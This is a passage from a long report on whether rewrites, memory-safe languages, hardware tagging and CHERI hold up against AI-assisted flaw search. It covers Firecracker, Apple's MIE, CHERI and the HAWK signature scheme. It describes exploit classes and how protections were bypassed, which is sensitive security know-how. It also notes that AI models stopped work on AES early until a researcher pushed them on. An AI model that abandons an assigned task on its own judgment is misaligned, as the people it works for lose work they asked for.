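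The searches also found 316 bugs outside the test set. People had already fixed or reported 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. In a separate search of current software, the models found a flaw in macOS that let any local user gain full control, and one in Caliptra, an open design for a security chip. They also found more than 100 errors in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs supplied by users are safe to run in the kernel. One of these errors had let local users gain extra privileges since 2020.

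The study is bad news for rewritten tools in the short run. Because the GNU tools show how uutils should behave, anyone can ask a model where the Rust version behaves differently and then check which differences are dangerous. The uutils developers can do the same and fix what they find before Ubuntu ships it. A team rewriting a well-documented program has a better description of correct behaviour than most developers have.

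### Which claim each strategy supports

Android's record supports the class-removal claim for memory flaws. Google stopped adding most of them, and the number of old ones has fallen since. The gap in memory flaws between Rust and C remains wide even after a large correction for the Rust code being newer. But the class disappears only from safe code. The flaws in CrabbyAVIF, Binder and the standard library were all in unsafe code, and an attacker with a good model will look there first, just as an attacker of seL4 would start with the unproved parts.

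The strategy also avoids most of the disadvantages of a rewrite, because the old code keeps its accumulated fixes. However, the old C and C++ remains in use and open to attack for years. AI search should shorten that exposure if Google and the phone makers can fix flaws as fast as models find them.

The core utilities also support the class-removal claim for memory errors, but for everything else they support Spolsky's side. The developers reintroduced mistakes that were no longer present in the GNU tools, and 113 issues is a lot for a set of simple commands. Nobody has measured whether the rewrite has more logic bugs per line than the original, so the equal-density claim is still unproved here. The honeymoon claim has little support for memory errors, since Zellic studied the tools for months and found many flaws, but none of the type Rust is meant to prevent.

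Whether a rewrite is worth the effort depends on the program. Google has also switched its Chromium browser to Rust code for reading PNG images, JSON data and web fonts. Such code constantly handles hostile input, memory errors in it can be disastrous, and published standards define most of what it should do. The `cp` command seldom handles such input, and much of its safety comes from behaviour that the GNU developers worked out over decades.

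## Firecracker: a new virtual machine monitor written in Rust

The `cp` command seldom handles hostile input, but a virtual machine monitor has to be designed for it. A virtual machine, or guest, is a computer that software creates inside a real one, called the host. The guest has its own operating system and what looks like its own memory and disk. The monitor runs the guest and keeps it apart from the host and from other guests. Cloud companies sell guests to almost anyone, so they have to assume that some customers are attackers. An attacker who gets from a guest to the host may be able to reach every other customer on the same machine.

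Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, wrote in Rust and released as open source in November 2018. It is new and small, but it runs on the Linux kernel, which is old and large.

### Why Amazon wrote its own monitor

AWS Lambda runs short programs for customers on demand, so they don't have to rent a whole server. Cloud companies had two main ways to keep these programs apart. Containers start quickly and use little memory, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. Virtual machines give each customer a separate kernel but were slower and used more resources. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), AWS first built Lambda on ordinary virtual machines for security, but could not make them scale as fast as customers wanted. Agache, Brooker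 and colleagues present a new virtual machine monitor in *Firecracker* (2020), and they considered the trade-off between security and efficiency unacceptable for a public cloud. By 2020, Firecracker supported millions of workloads and handled trillions of requests a month.

Firecracker shares the work of running a guest with KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that lets the guest run directly on the processor. Most of the guest's instructions run at full speed without supervision. When the guest tries to perform a privileged operation or use a device, the processor stops it and hands control to KVM, which handles the request or passes it to Firecracker. Firecracker carries out the requests it receives with ordinary calls to Linux. *Firecracker* (2021), a set of notes on the Amazon paper, points out that this arrangement lets the monitor stay very simple.

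The monitor's main remaining job is to imitate devices. QEMU, an older monitor written in C, imitates a wide range of real hardware. Firecracker imitates little more than the devices a minimal Linux guest needs, such as a disk, a network card and a serial console. The code for an imitated device takes input from the guest, so leaving out a device removes one place where that input could reach a flaw.

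A companion program called the jailer starts the Firecracker process with a restricted view of the host's files and resources, then takes away its privileges. Filters also block system calls that Firecracker doesn't need. If an attacker breaks out of a guest and takes over the Firecracker process, these restrictions should limit the damage.

Firecracker's design was only partly new in 2018. Its developers started from a branch of crosvm, Google's Rust monitor for ChromeOS, according to their slides, *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (2020). The jailer also turns on restrictions that the Linux kernel enforces, so both of Firecracker's barriers depend on the same old kernel. The README warns that Firecracker's security depends on a well-configured Linux host.

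### An AI-found flaw in a new component

On April 7, 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) disclosed an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker. Someone with root access in a guest could use it to crash the Firecracker process or possibly run code on the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. AWS thanked Anthropic for reporting it, and Anthropic lists it publicly among the vulnerabilities its Claude models have found. AI-assisted search has therefore found a memory flaw in a clean-slate system written in Rust.

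The practical danger was smaller than that score suggests. Running code on the host required extra conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. AWS wrote that none of its services were affected, without explaining why, and the CVE record at GCVE (2026) listed no exploitation as of April 20. The custom kernel requirement would offer less protection to a small hosting company that lets customers bring their own kernels.

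The flaw was in the PCI transport, one of two channels through which a guest can set up and use its devices. The release notes in *Firecracker v1.13.0* list PCI support as a new option, and AWS lists that version as the earliest affected. The project's change record (Firecracker, 2025) dates the work to August 2025, so the code was about eight months old when AWS announced the flaw. The older channel, MMIO, is still the default and is not affected, which makes this flaw a clear example of the churn claim.

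*Firecracker v1.14.4*, the release notes for one of the two versions that fixed the flaw, describes what appears to be the repair. The PCI transport now makes guests set up a device in the proper order, as the MMIO transport already did. The PCI transport had thus lacked a protection that the older MMIO transport had, much as Ubuntu's Rust tools lacked protections that the GNU tools had. But the two transports were in the same program and language, so the developers could have compared them line by line.

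Rust's compiler could not have caught the missing check, because it has no information about the order in which a guest should set up a device. Since the mistake could corrupt memory, some unsafe code presumably relied on the guest's settings, just as unsafe code in Linux's Binder driver relied on a list staying unchanged. A monitor has many uses for unsafe code, since it must read and write the guest's memory at addresses the guest supplies.

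Version 1.14.4 also fixed a milder flaw that let a guest make Firecracker use too much of the host's memory by requesting random numbers. A memory-safe language does not prevent that kind of mistake.

Firecracker keeps gaining features. *Firecracker v1.14.0* lists a new type of storage device and a way to add memory to a running guest, and *Firecracker v1.16.0* lists a preview of attaching and removing PCI devices while the guest runs. Each of these adds code that handles a guest's input. The developers reduce the risk by making some new features optional, so CVE-2026-5747 threatened only users who had switched PCI on. Switching it off protected them but made Firecracker somewhat slower.

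### A logic bug in the jailer

In January 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) announced a flaw in the jailer. In some circumstances, a user on the host could make the jailer overwrite any file there. The flaw involved a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, so that writing to the link changes the other file. This is a logic bug, since the jailer did not corrupt any memory. It resembles the largest group of flaws in Ubuntu's Rust tools, where a file name could also lead to the wrong place.

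An attacker would have needed access to the host and to the jailer's folder, which a guest doesn't normally have. AWS restricts access to both, so its own services were safe. It advised users who could not update to restrict access in the same way.

AWS lists version 1.13.1 and all earlier versions as affected, so the flaw may be much older than the one in the PCI transport. It may date from the early days of the jailer, in which case it went unreported for years in a small, open-source program whose whole purpose is security. This gives some support to the honeymoon claim, although AWS credits an independent researcher with finding the flaw and doesn't mention AI. According to the notes in *Firecracker v1.15.0*, the jailer now refuses symbolic links when it copies the Firecracker program into place.

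### The flaw in an unnamed monitor

On the day AWS announced CVE-2026-5747, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a memory-corruption flaw in a production virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw let a malicious guest write out of bounds into the memory of the monitor's process on the host. The mistake was in unsafe code, which they argue no monitor can avoid.

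Anthropic withheld the monitor's name because the monitor's developers had not yet fixed the flaw. It published a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its report so that anyone can later check that the report existed in April. The description fits CVE-2026-5747, but as of early December 2026 Anthropic does not seem to have said that the two flaws are the same. Other monitors, including crosvm and Cloud Hypervisor, are also written in Rust, so the two accounts may describe one flaw or two. They shouldn't count as separate evidence against memory-safe monitors until Anthropic names the program.

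Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working exploit, although Carlini and colleagues thought that crashing the host would be easy and that the flaw could conceivably form part of a longer attack. This failure is only modest evidence for the newer design. The model also failed to exploit any of the remotely reachable memory flaws it found in Linux, even after several thousand scans, because Linux has several layers of protection. But it did gain complete control of FreeBSD, another old system written in C, remotely. The protections around a flaw seem to matter at least as much as the language the code is written in.

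Carlini and colleagues don't report how many runs the search of the monitor took or what it cost, so the effort can't be compared with the thousand runs on OpenBSD. Nobody seems to have published an AI search that put equal effort into Firecracker and QEMU either.

### The 2026 flaws in KVM and QEMU

More serious flaws came to light that summer in KVM, the layer beneath Firecracker. On July 6, 2026, Hyunwoo Kim published Januscape, a flaw that lets a guest corrupt the memory of the host's kernel. Paganini (2026), in *Januscape*, reports that the flaw had been in Linux since August 2010 and that the exploit was the first publicly documented guest-to-host exploit for KVM to work on both Intel and AMD processors. Arnold (2026) of Canonical writes in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that the published demonstration only crashes the host. But Ars Technica's *Google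 pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that a guest could gain root on the host, and the size of Google's reward suggests that the company believed the flaw could do more than cause a crash.

A month earlier, Kim had reported ITScape, which according to *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) was the first publicly documented escape from a guest to the host on KVM for Arm processors. The two escapes became public within about a month of each other and together affected all three major makes of processor. Kim found both, which suggests that few people had searched the relevant code closely, and more such flaws may follow.

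In 2026, QEMU had at least one flaw similar to the one in Firecracker's PCI transport, CVE-2026-50626. Both monitors placed too few limits on how a guest could set the size of a device's queue, the area of memory where the guest leaves requests for the device. QEMU's *virtio*, the note on the code change that fixed QEMU's flaw, explains that a guest could cause reads and writes outside the intended memory, but does not describe an escape to the host. Rust did not stop Firecracker's developers from making nearly the same mistake as QEMU's, with the same kind of result.

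| Flaw | Where it was | Age when published | Most serious reported result | Could an ordinary Firecracker guest use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker's PCI transport | About 8 months | Possible code execution on the host, under extra conditions | Only with PCI switched on |
| CVE-2026-1386 | Firecracker's jailer | Unclear | Overwriting files on the host | No, it requires access to the host |
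| Januscape | KVM on Intel and AMD | Nearly 16 years | Root on the host | No, unless the guest can run its own virtual machines |
| ITScape | KVM on Arm | Unclear | Escape to the host | Unclear |
| CVE-2026-50626 | QEMU | Unclear | Reads and writes outside the intended memory | No, Firecracker does not use QEMU |

These flaws are examples, not a complete count for the year, so they can't show which program has the most. Comparing their ages also unfairly favours Firecracker, because code written in 2025 can't contain a 16-year-old flaw. Their consequences are more informative. Januscape corrupts the kernel, which controls the whole host, whereas an attacker who uses CVE-2026-5747 to take over the Firecracker process is still restricted by the jailer.

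### Which flaws reach a Firecracker host

Firecracker relies on KVM, so any flaw in KVM is also in Firecracker's trusted computing base. Whether a guest can exploit the flaw depends on which parts of KVM the guest can reach.

Januscape requires nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) quotes Kim's warning that the hosts at risk are those that offer it to untrusted guests, particularly in public clouds such as Google's and Amazon's. iximiuz Labs, a training site that runs its practice machines on Firecracker, says in its documentation page *Running VMs Inside Playground VMs (Nested Virtualization)* that Firecracker doesn't give its guests the processor features that nested virtualization needs. An ordinary Firecracker guest therefore should not be able to use Januscape. This protection comes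 from Firecracker's small set of features and would be the same if Firecracker were written in C.

That protection does not extend to the host computer when someone runs Firecracker inside a rented virtual machine. Oracle says its cloud customers need nested virtualization on the outer machine to do this. Januscape requires the same feature, so the cloud company's host is at risk from the customer, or from an attacker who takes control of the rented machine, until the company updates the host's kernel.

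ITScape is harder to judge because it is unclear whether Firecracker's guests can reach the faulty code. Firecracker also runs on Arm, and the flaw is in KVM's code for imitating the chip that delivers interrupts, the signals that a device needs the processor's attention. Every guest needs interrupts in some form, but a monitor can leave out some ways of delivering them. Nanos uses the flaw to argue for minimal systems, in which a guest may have no path to the faulty code.

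A flaw in a part of KVM that every guest must use would expose a Firecracker host as easily as a QEMU host. The jailer would be little help, because an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore the restrictions that the kernel enforces. seL4 had a comparable flaw, but only in an unproved configuration. Linux is far larger and has no proof, so Firecracker's users mainly depend on installing kernel fixes quickly and turning off features they don't need. iximiuz Labs, for example, turned off nested virtualization after a series of serious flaws in KVM and Linux. Its lesson on confining Firecracker with the jailer, *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer*, which needs nested virtualization, has been unavailable since.

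## Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement: hardware protection for an old kernel

Amazon put a new monitor on top of an old kernel. Apple also kept its old kernel, XNU, which runs iPhones and Macs and has parts that go back to the 1980s. Apple changed its processors to make the remaining memory flaws in XNU's C and C++ code harder to exploit, instead of rewriting the code. It introduced this protection, called Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. According to Apple's *Operating system integrity*, MIE requires an A19, M5 or later processor.

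### How memory tagging works

Memory tagging assigns a small number, called a tag, to each piece of memory and to each pointer, the stored address a program uses to reach that memory. The processor compares the two tags at every access and stops the program if they differ. In Arm's version, each tag is four bits long and covers 16 bytes of memory.

Suppose three neighbouring blocks have the tags 3, 9 and 5. A pointer with tag 9 works anywhere in the middle block. If the program uses that pointer to write past the end of the block, the write reaches memory with tag 5, and the processor stops it. Tagging also catches a program that keeps using a block after giving it back. When the system reuses the block, it changes the tag, so the old pointer no longer matches.

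Four bits allow only 16 tags, so a stray pointer to a random block has the right tag about once in 16 tries. An attacker who needs two matches succeeds about once in 256 tries, and every failure crashes the program and leaves a record. Tagging works only while the tags stay secret, because an attacker who can find them out doesn't have to guess.

Arm published its tagging design in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. According to *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, Apple thought the design was too weak to stop attackers because one mode reported errors late, which gave attackers a short time to act, and because the processor didn't check access to memory without tags. Arm and Apple corrected these weaknesses in an enhanced version in 2022.

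MIE combines the enhanced tags with two other protections. Apple's memory allocators, the code that hands out memory, keep different types of data in separate areas, so an attacker can't easily put one type where the program expects another. The allocators work in units of 16 kilobytes, too large to separate small objects of the same type, so Apple uses tags for those.

The remaining protection keeps the tags secret. To save time, modern processors guess which instructions come next and start on them early. They discard the work if the guess was wrong, but the discarded work affects timing in ways that can reveal secrets. Researchers had already used these timing effects to get around tagging on Google's Pixel phones. Apple designed its chips so that tags don't influence the guessing. It also restricted a related leak called Spectre variant 1, and estimates that an attacker would now typically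 need at least 25 suitable pieces of code to exploit it reliably.

### What Apple claimed after five years

Apple called MIE the biggest improvement to memory safety in the history of consumer operating systems. MIE is always on and protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Apple's own attack team tried to break it from 2020 to 2025, first on paper and later on prototype chips. The team tested exploit chains that spyware companies had used against iPhones, along with recent flaws that it expected to have the best chance of surviving. It could not rebuild any of the chains under MIE, even by substituting new flaws for the old ones.

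Apple's stated aim for MIE was to make spyware much more expensive to develop and maintain. It conceded that some flaws survive MIE, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block and so never reaches memory with a different tag, but described them as extremely rare. The testing was long and serious, but Apple's employees carried it out on Apple's own product, and most of it took place before AI models were much help in building exploits.

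### The Calif exploit

On May 14, 2026, the security firm Calif announced a macOS kernel exploit that worked despite MIE (Daring Fireball, *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit*, 2026). Bruce Dang of Calif had found two flaws in macOS on April 25. Dion Blazakis joined the firm two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and by May 1 they had a working exploit. It went from an ordinary user account to root on an M5 Mac with MIE active in the kernel. Calif believes this was the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on a machine with MIE.

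Claude Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit. Calif reports that the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known bug classes, but that bypassing a new protection like MIE was hard for it alone and required human expertise.

The attack was local, so an attacker would first need an account on the Mac or a malicious program running there. It also targeted a Mac, whereas Apple designed MIE mainly to protect iPhones from spyware. Spyware usually has to get in from outside and escape from an app before it can attack the kernel, so Calif's exploit would be only the last stage of such an attack.

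Calif has not published what the work cost or how many other flaws it considered first. Nobody knows how long the same experts would have needed without the model, and teams that tried and failed seldom publish. The exploit shows that a few skilled people with a strong model could beat MIE in under a week, at least once, but it doesn't establish the average cost. Under a week is still much faster than one would expect from Apple's account, in which years of work by its own team produced no working chain.

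### Attacks that break no tag rule

Calif described its exploit as "data-only". Privacy Guides' *First Public Kernel Memory Exploit of on Apple's M5 Chip Found* explains that such an attack doesn't divert a program from its normal path. Instead, the attacker changes the data the program uses. For instance, if an attacker could change the kernel's record of which user owns a program, the kernel's permission checks would run as designed but give the wrong result.

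A tag check confirms only that a pointer's tag matches the tag on the memory it reaches, not that the value there is right or that the program is reading it as the right type. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) lists one of Calif's flaws as a type confusion, in which a program treats one type of data as another. The other was a failure to initialise memory, which can let a program read data left there from earlier use. A program can make either mistake through a pointer with the correct tag.

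Tagging still makes these attacks harder, because it blocks many of the usual ways to turn a small bug into control of the machine. Calif itself calls MIE the best protection of its type and says Apple never meant it to be "hacker-proof".

### Apple's fix and later attempts

Apple said in May that it was reviewing Calif's report to validate the findings, according to MacTrast. It fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6 on July 27, about eleven weeks after Calif delivered the report in person. Apple credits four other parties besides Calif with reporting the type confusion. Those four may not have built exploits, but a flaw that five parties report within months is unlikely to stay secret for long.

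The update also shows how many flaws MIE leaves in place. At least 13 of the 27 fixes Apple lists under "Kernel" are for errors that tagging is meant to catch, in which the kernel accesses memory outside a block or uses a block it has already freed. For ten of the 13, the only effect Apple lists is a system crash. However, it lists the same effect for the type confusion that Calif used in gaining root access, so these descriptions are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. The list covers every Mac that runs the system, including older ones without MIE, and doesn't indicate which flaws an attacker could exploit on an M5.

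On the day of the fix, Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* publicly described the two flaws and invited other people and AI systems to build their own exploits. The security researcher Matt Suiche gave the task to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. *Calif MIE, Part I*, the agent's account published under the name Twinkle, reports about 43 hours of active work. By August 5 the agent had completed several intermediate steps but had not gained root access. Suiche reviewed the work but did not choose the technical approach.

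This is weak evidence about MIE. The agent worked mainly in a virtual machine, and Twinkle attributes much of the difficulty to conditions there that a real Mac would not have had. The agent also started from Calif's description, so it didn't have to find the flaws. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a complete independent reproduction.

Calif kept finding ways into Apple's systems, including two exploits from August that gave remote root access to macOS without a login and took four hours (Calif, 2026). It is unclear from Calif's research list whether either exploit had to get past MIE. If they relied on logic bugs, memory tagging would not have stopped them.

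### CHERI: a processor that checks every pointer

CHERI changes the processor more radically. SRI International and the University of Cambridge began work on it in 2010 under a DARPA programme for clean-slate design of both hardware and software.

On an ordinary processor a pointer is just a number, and any code that has the right number can reach the memory at that address. CHERI replaces the number with a capability, which also records where the permitted memory begins and ends and whether the program may read it, write to it or run it as code. In seL4 the kernel keeps the capabilities, whereas in CHERI the processor checks one at every memory access. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the format on Arm's prototype, which uses 64 bits for the address, 64 for the limits and permissions, and one hidden bit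 that marks the capability as valid.

A program can narrow a capability but never widen it. If the program overwrites any part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the hidden bit and the pointer stops working. A program that requests 100 bytes gets a pointer to exactly those bytes, and the processor blocks every attempt to use it to access the next byte.

Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) stresses that CHERI's protection doesn't depend on a secret. Defences that do have tended to fail because attackers eventually find a way to leak the secret. This matters for the honeymoon claim because further study may reveal a new way to read Apple's tags, but it won't let a program reach outside the limits of a valid capability unless the processor has a design fault or trusted software sets the limits wrongly.

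Freed memory is harder for CHERI to protect, because a pointer to a freed block still has valid limits. Before the block is reused, software has to search memory for leftover pointers to it and cancel them. This process, called revocation, takes time. CheriBSD, the version of FreeBSD adapted to CHERI, did not have revocation in its kernel as of 2025, and Li and colleagues were unsure whether it could be made fast enough there.

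### How many flaws CHERI would stop

Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020), in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, assessed all the memory flaws reported to Microsoft in 2019. They concluded that CHERI and other protections would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. Microsoft later put the figure at about 43% for CHERI's bounds combined with existing protections, and almost 70% with revocation added. The two accounts seem to count the other protections differently, but much of the benefit in both depends on handling freed memory.

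Kernels have more flaws that CHERI can't stop. Li and colleagues examined 439 vulnerabilities in Linux and FreeBSD, including a set of Linux driver flaws that an earlier study had used to estimate the effect of Rust.

| Flaws examined | CHERI without revocation | CHERI with revocation | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 439 kernel flaws | 35% | 61% | No estimate |
| Linux driver flaws | 38% | 70% | 84% |

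CHERI stops most of the errors that let an attacker read and write memory at will, so the flaws it blocks tend to be the most dangerous. It does not stop a program from freeing the same block twice, leaking leftover data, running out of resources or skipping a permission check. Adapting existing code to CHERI takes much less work than rewriting it in Rust. The FreeBSD kernel took seven months to adapt, and many drivers needed changes to only a few lines.

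CHERI might have stopped only one of the two flaws that Calif used. A CHERI processor doesn't let a program use ordinary data as a pointer, which prevents some type confusions, but it doesn't detect when a program uses one valid pointer in place of another. According to Li and colleagues' analysis, CHERI would not have prevented uninitialised memory from leaking data.

Few public results show how CHERI holds up under attack. Joly and colleagues built exploits for several flaws on CheriBSD running in an emulator, and concluded that CHERI was excellent at enforcing limits but needed other defenses against misuse of freed memory and type confusion. The blog roundofthree describes a test of CHERI against flaws in the nginx web server taken from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and fix bugs. CHERI stopped most of the overflows, but one flaw could still leak privileged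 information from freed memory before revocation took effect. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) reports that CHERI protects against a flaw found by a language model. Davis works for Capabilities Limited, which develops CHERI software. None of these was a sustained AI search for ways around CHERI itself, so its good record may partly reflect how few people have a reason to attack it.

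### CHERI hardware in 2026

Few people can buy a CHERI processor. Arm released its Morello prototype in 2022 on a limited number of test boards. The CHERI Alliance, the industry group that promotes the technology, found in *CHERI Adoption* (2026) that most projects were still evaluations, prototypes or early pilots, and named the shortage of production chips as one of the main obstacles.

CHERI hardware is furthest along in small devices. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced in March that SCI Semiconductor had received its first ICENI chips, which run at up to 250 MHz and suit embedded devices rather than laptops or servers. *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026), from Today's Startup News, reports that the company raised £5 million in September to increase production.

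Microsoft says CHERI's progress is slow because developers won't adapt their programs to a processor nobody uses, and manufacturers won't build a processor that has no programs. CHERI pointers are twice the usual size, so developers must at least recompile old C programs and usually have to change some code. Memory tagging, which MIE uses, works with nearly all existing programs. Apple also makes both the chips and the operating system, so Apple could put MIE in every new iPhone at once.

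### Raising the cost or removing the flaw

If MIE makes most memory flaws useless to an attacker but not all of them, its value depends on how many flaws the attacker can find. Suppose, hypothetically, that one flaw in 1,000 is still exploitable. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one of n flaws works is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for ten flaws and 63% for 1,000. Making flaws easier to find can therefore raise an attacker's chance of success even if the protection itself is no weaker. Calif, which reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and late July, makes the same argument without the numbers.

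An attacker cannot use overflows that CHERI fully covers to take control, no matter how many they find. But the mistakes are still in the code, and triggering one makes the processor stop the program. Microsoft notes that killing the affected component is probably the only safe response, so an attacker can still cause a crash. A memory-safe language rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs, which matters for a server or a vehicle that has to keep working.

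MIE protects devices that people already own, including from flaws nobody has found yet. It also gives Apple more time to fix flaws, which those reported in 2026 suggest it will need. In the stock-and-flow model, MIE changes neither the number of flaws that developers add nor the rate at which people find them. To reduce the number added, Apple writes new code, and replacements for some existing code, in Swift, its own memory-safe language. By June 2026, the kernel contained some Swift, which Calif was already analyzing.

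## HAWK: a new signature scheme weakened by an AI-found attack

Rust and memory tagging protect a program against mistakes in its code. Neither helps if the code correctly follows a cryptographic scheme whose mathematics is weaker than its designers believed. HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, had such a weakness. An AI model found an attack on it in 60 hours, after cryptographers had reviewed the scheme for two years. This case bears directly on the honeymoon claim.

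### What signatures are for and how NIST selects them

A digital signature shows who issued a message or file and that nobody has changed it since. The signer creates signatures with a secret private key, and anyone can check them with the linked public key. Browsers use signatures to confirm that they have reached the real website, and phones use them to confirm that an update comes from the manufacturer. AI labs need them for the firmware and software on their servers. Anyone who could work out a phone manufacturer's private key from its public key could issue a malicious update that all of that manufacturer's phones would accept.

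In today's common schemes, that calculation would take far too long. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, or finding the two primes that multiply to a given large number. Elliptic-curve schemes rely on a different problem and have shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody has built one yet, but replacing a scheme takes many years. Cryptographers are therefore already moving to "post-quantum" schemes, which rely on problems that no known quantum method solves quickly. Many of these schemes, including HAWK, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

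NIST, the US standards agency, chooses new schemes through public contests. Designers publish every detail, cryptographers try to break the candidates, and NIST drops the weaker ones over several rounds. The first post-quantum contest produced ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which signs data. NIST finalised both on August 13, 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026).

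In 2022 NIST asked for additional signature schemes, and HAWK reached the third round. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) names Léo Ducas as one of HAWK's designers. Ducas also helped design the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so inexperience doesn't explain HAWK's weakness.

### The attack and the withdrawal

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and several copies of Mythos Preview found the attack. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They mostly managed the project, for example by advising the models on how to keep track of ideas. The models read the published research, worked out the attack and confirmed it by running it. One copy dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible before another showed that it worked.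 Using the models cost about $100,000.

Human reviewers had come close to finding the attack. Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of weakness would make HAWK vulnerable, but nobody had determined whether HAWK had it.

The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength, which is much worse than halving the attacker's work. Suppose that breaking a scheme takes 2^128 steps (this figure is illustrative, not HAWK's own). Halving the work would leave 2^127 steps, which is still infeasible. Halving the key strength halves the exponent, leaving 2^64 steps. At a trillion steps a second, 2^128 steps would take about ten billion billion years, while 2^64 would take about seven months.

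The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a private key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. The designers could have restored the intended strength by doubling the key size, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, about 17 hours after publication according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. The newsletter points out that they had already had weeks to check the mathematics. HAWK was still a candidate and no deployed system used it, so nobody had to replace anything.

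### Whether HAWK looked safe only because it was new

HAWK's two clean years were clearly weak evidence of its strength, as the honeymoon claim would predict. The same thing had happened before without AI. SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on an encryption key, was still a candidate in NIST's first contest in July 2022 when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it completely in about an hour on a laptop. The idea behind SIKE was eleven years old by then, and the attack used a theorem from 1997, so a scheme's honeymoon can be long.

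A better test is to search equally hard for attacks on an old scheme. Anthropic came close to this when it spent another $100,000 or so on an attack on AES, a US standard since 2001 and the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles data by repeating one operation for ten rounds, and researchers gauge its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic later tried attacking other ciphers too.

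| Scheme | Status | What Mythos Preview achieved | Effect on the full scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Candidate, never deployed | Cut the cost of breaking HAWK-256 from 2^64 steps to 2^38 | Key strength roughly halved |
| AES-128 | US standard since 2001 | Made the best attack on 7 of 10 rounds 200 to 800 times faster, though still impractical | None |
| LEA | International standard since 2019 | Broke 13 of 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer | None |
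| Serpent-128 | Older published cipher | Broke 6 of 32 rounds in practice | None |

AES held up far better than HAWK, and the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) calls the two findings "very different in quality". The model also made much more progress against LEA than against AES, which is older and better studied. Both comparisons fit the honeymoon claim.

HAWK and AES differ in more than age. A signature scheme like HAWK has to publish a key that is mathematically tied to the secret one, which gives an attacker more structure to work with than a cipher like AES does. The models also stopped work on AES early at first, on the grounds that it is the most-studied cipher in existence, and looked for new ideas only after a researcher told them to. Some old schemes may look strong under AI search partly because their reputation leads models to stop searching early.

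### What AI has done to RSA and elliptic curves

Recent progress against RSA, which dates from 1977, suggests that long study does not make a scheme safe from AI-assisted attack. In September 2026 PostQuantum.com reported that RSA-896 had been factored with Claude, 16 days after RSA-260 was factored. Both numbers come from a public list of factoring challenges. RSA-896 has 896 bits, while RSA-260 is named for its 260 decimal digits and has 862 bits. RSA-250, which has 829 bits, was factored in 2020.

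RSA keys in use today normally have at least 2,048 bits. By the standard formula for the best published factoring method, a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. Two records in 16 days is very fast progress on the challenge list, but it doesn't bring 2,048-bit keys within reach. A record can also come from better software or more computing power, without a new weakness in RSA.

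The news about elliptic curves may be more serious. On December 2, 2026, NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government bodies jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the affected schemes. The same day, NSA told operators of classified and military systems to move to post-quantum schemes immediately.

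Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that NSA's guidance tells operators to remove certain schemes without describing any of them as broken. None of these schemes were approved for national security systems anyway, which would be reason enough to remove them.

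*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) adds that Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of these curves, was broken. Cryptographers also call a scheme broken when the attack on it is too slow to carry out. The experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. According to *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026), there was no public paper on any weakness in P-256 as of December 4.

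If Valsorda is right, about forty years of public study missed a serious weakness in elliptic curves. Human scrutiny would then be a poor guide to how well a scheme of any age withstands AI, so the honeymoon claim would need correcting.

### How the newer lattice standards have held up

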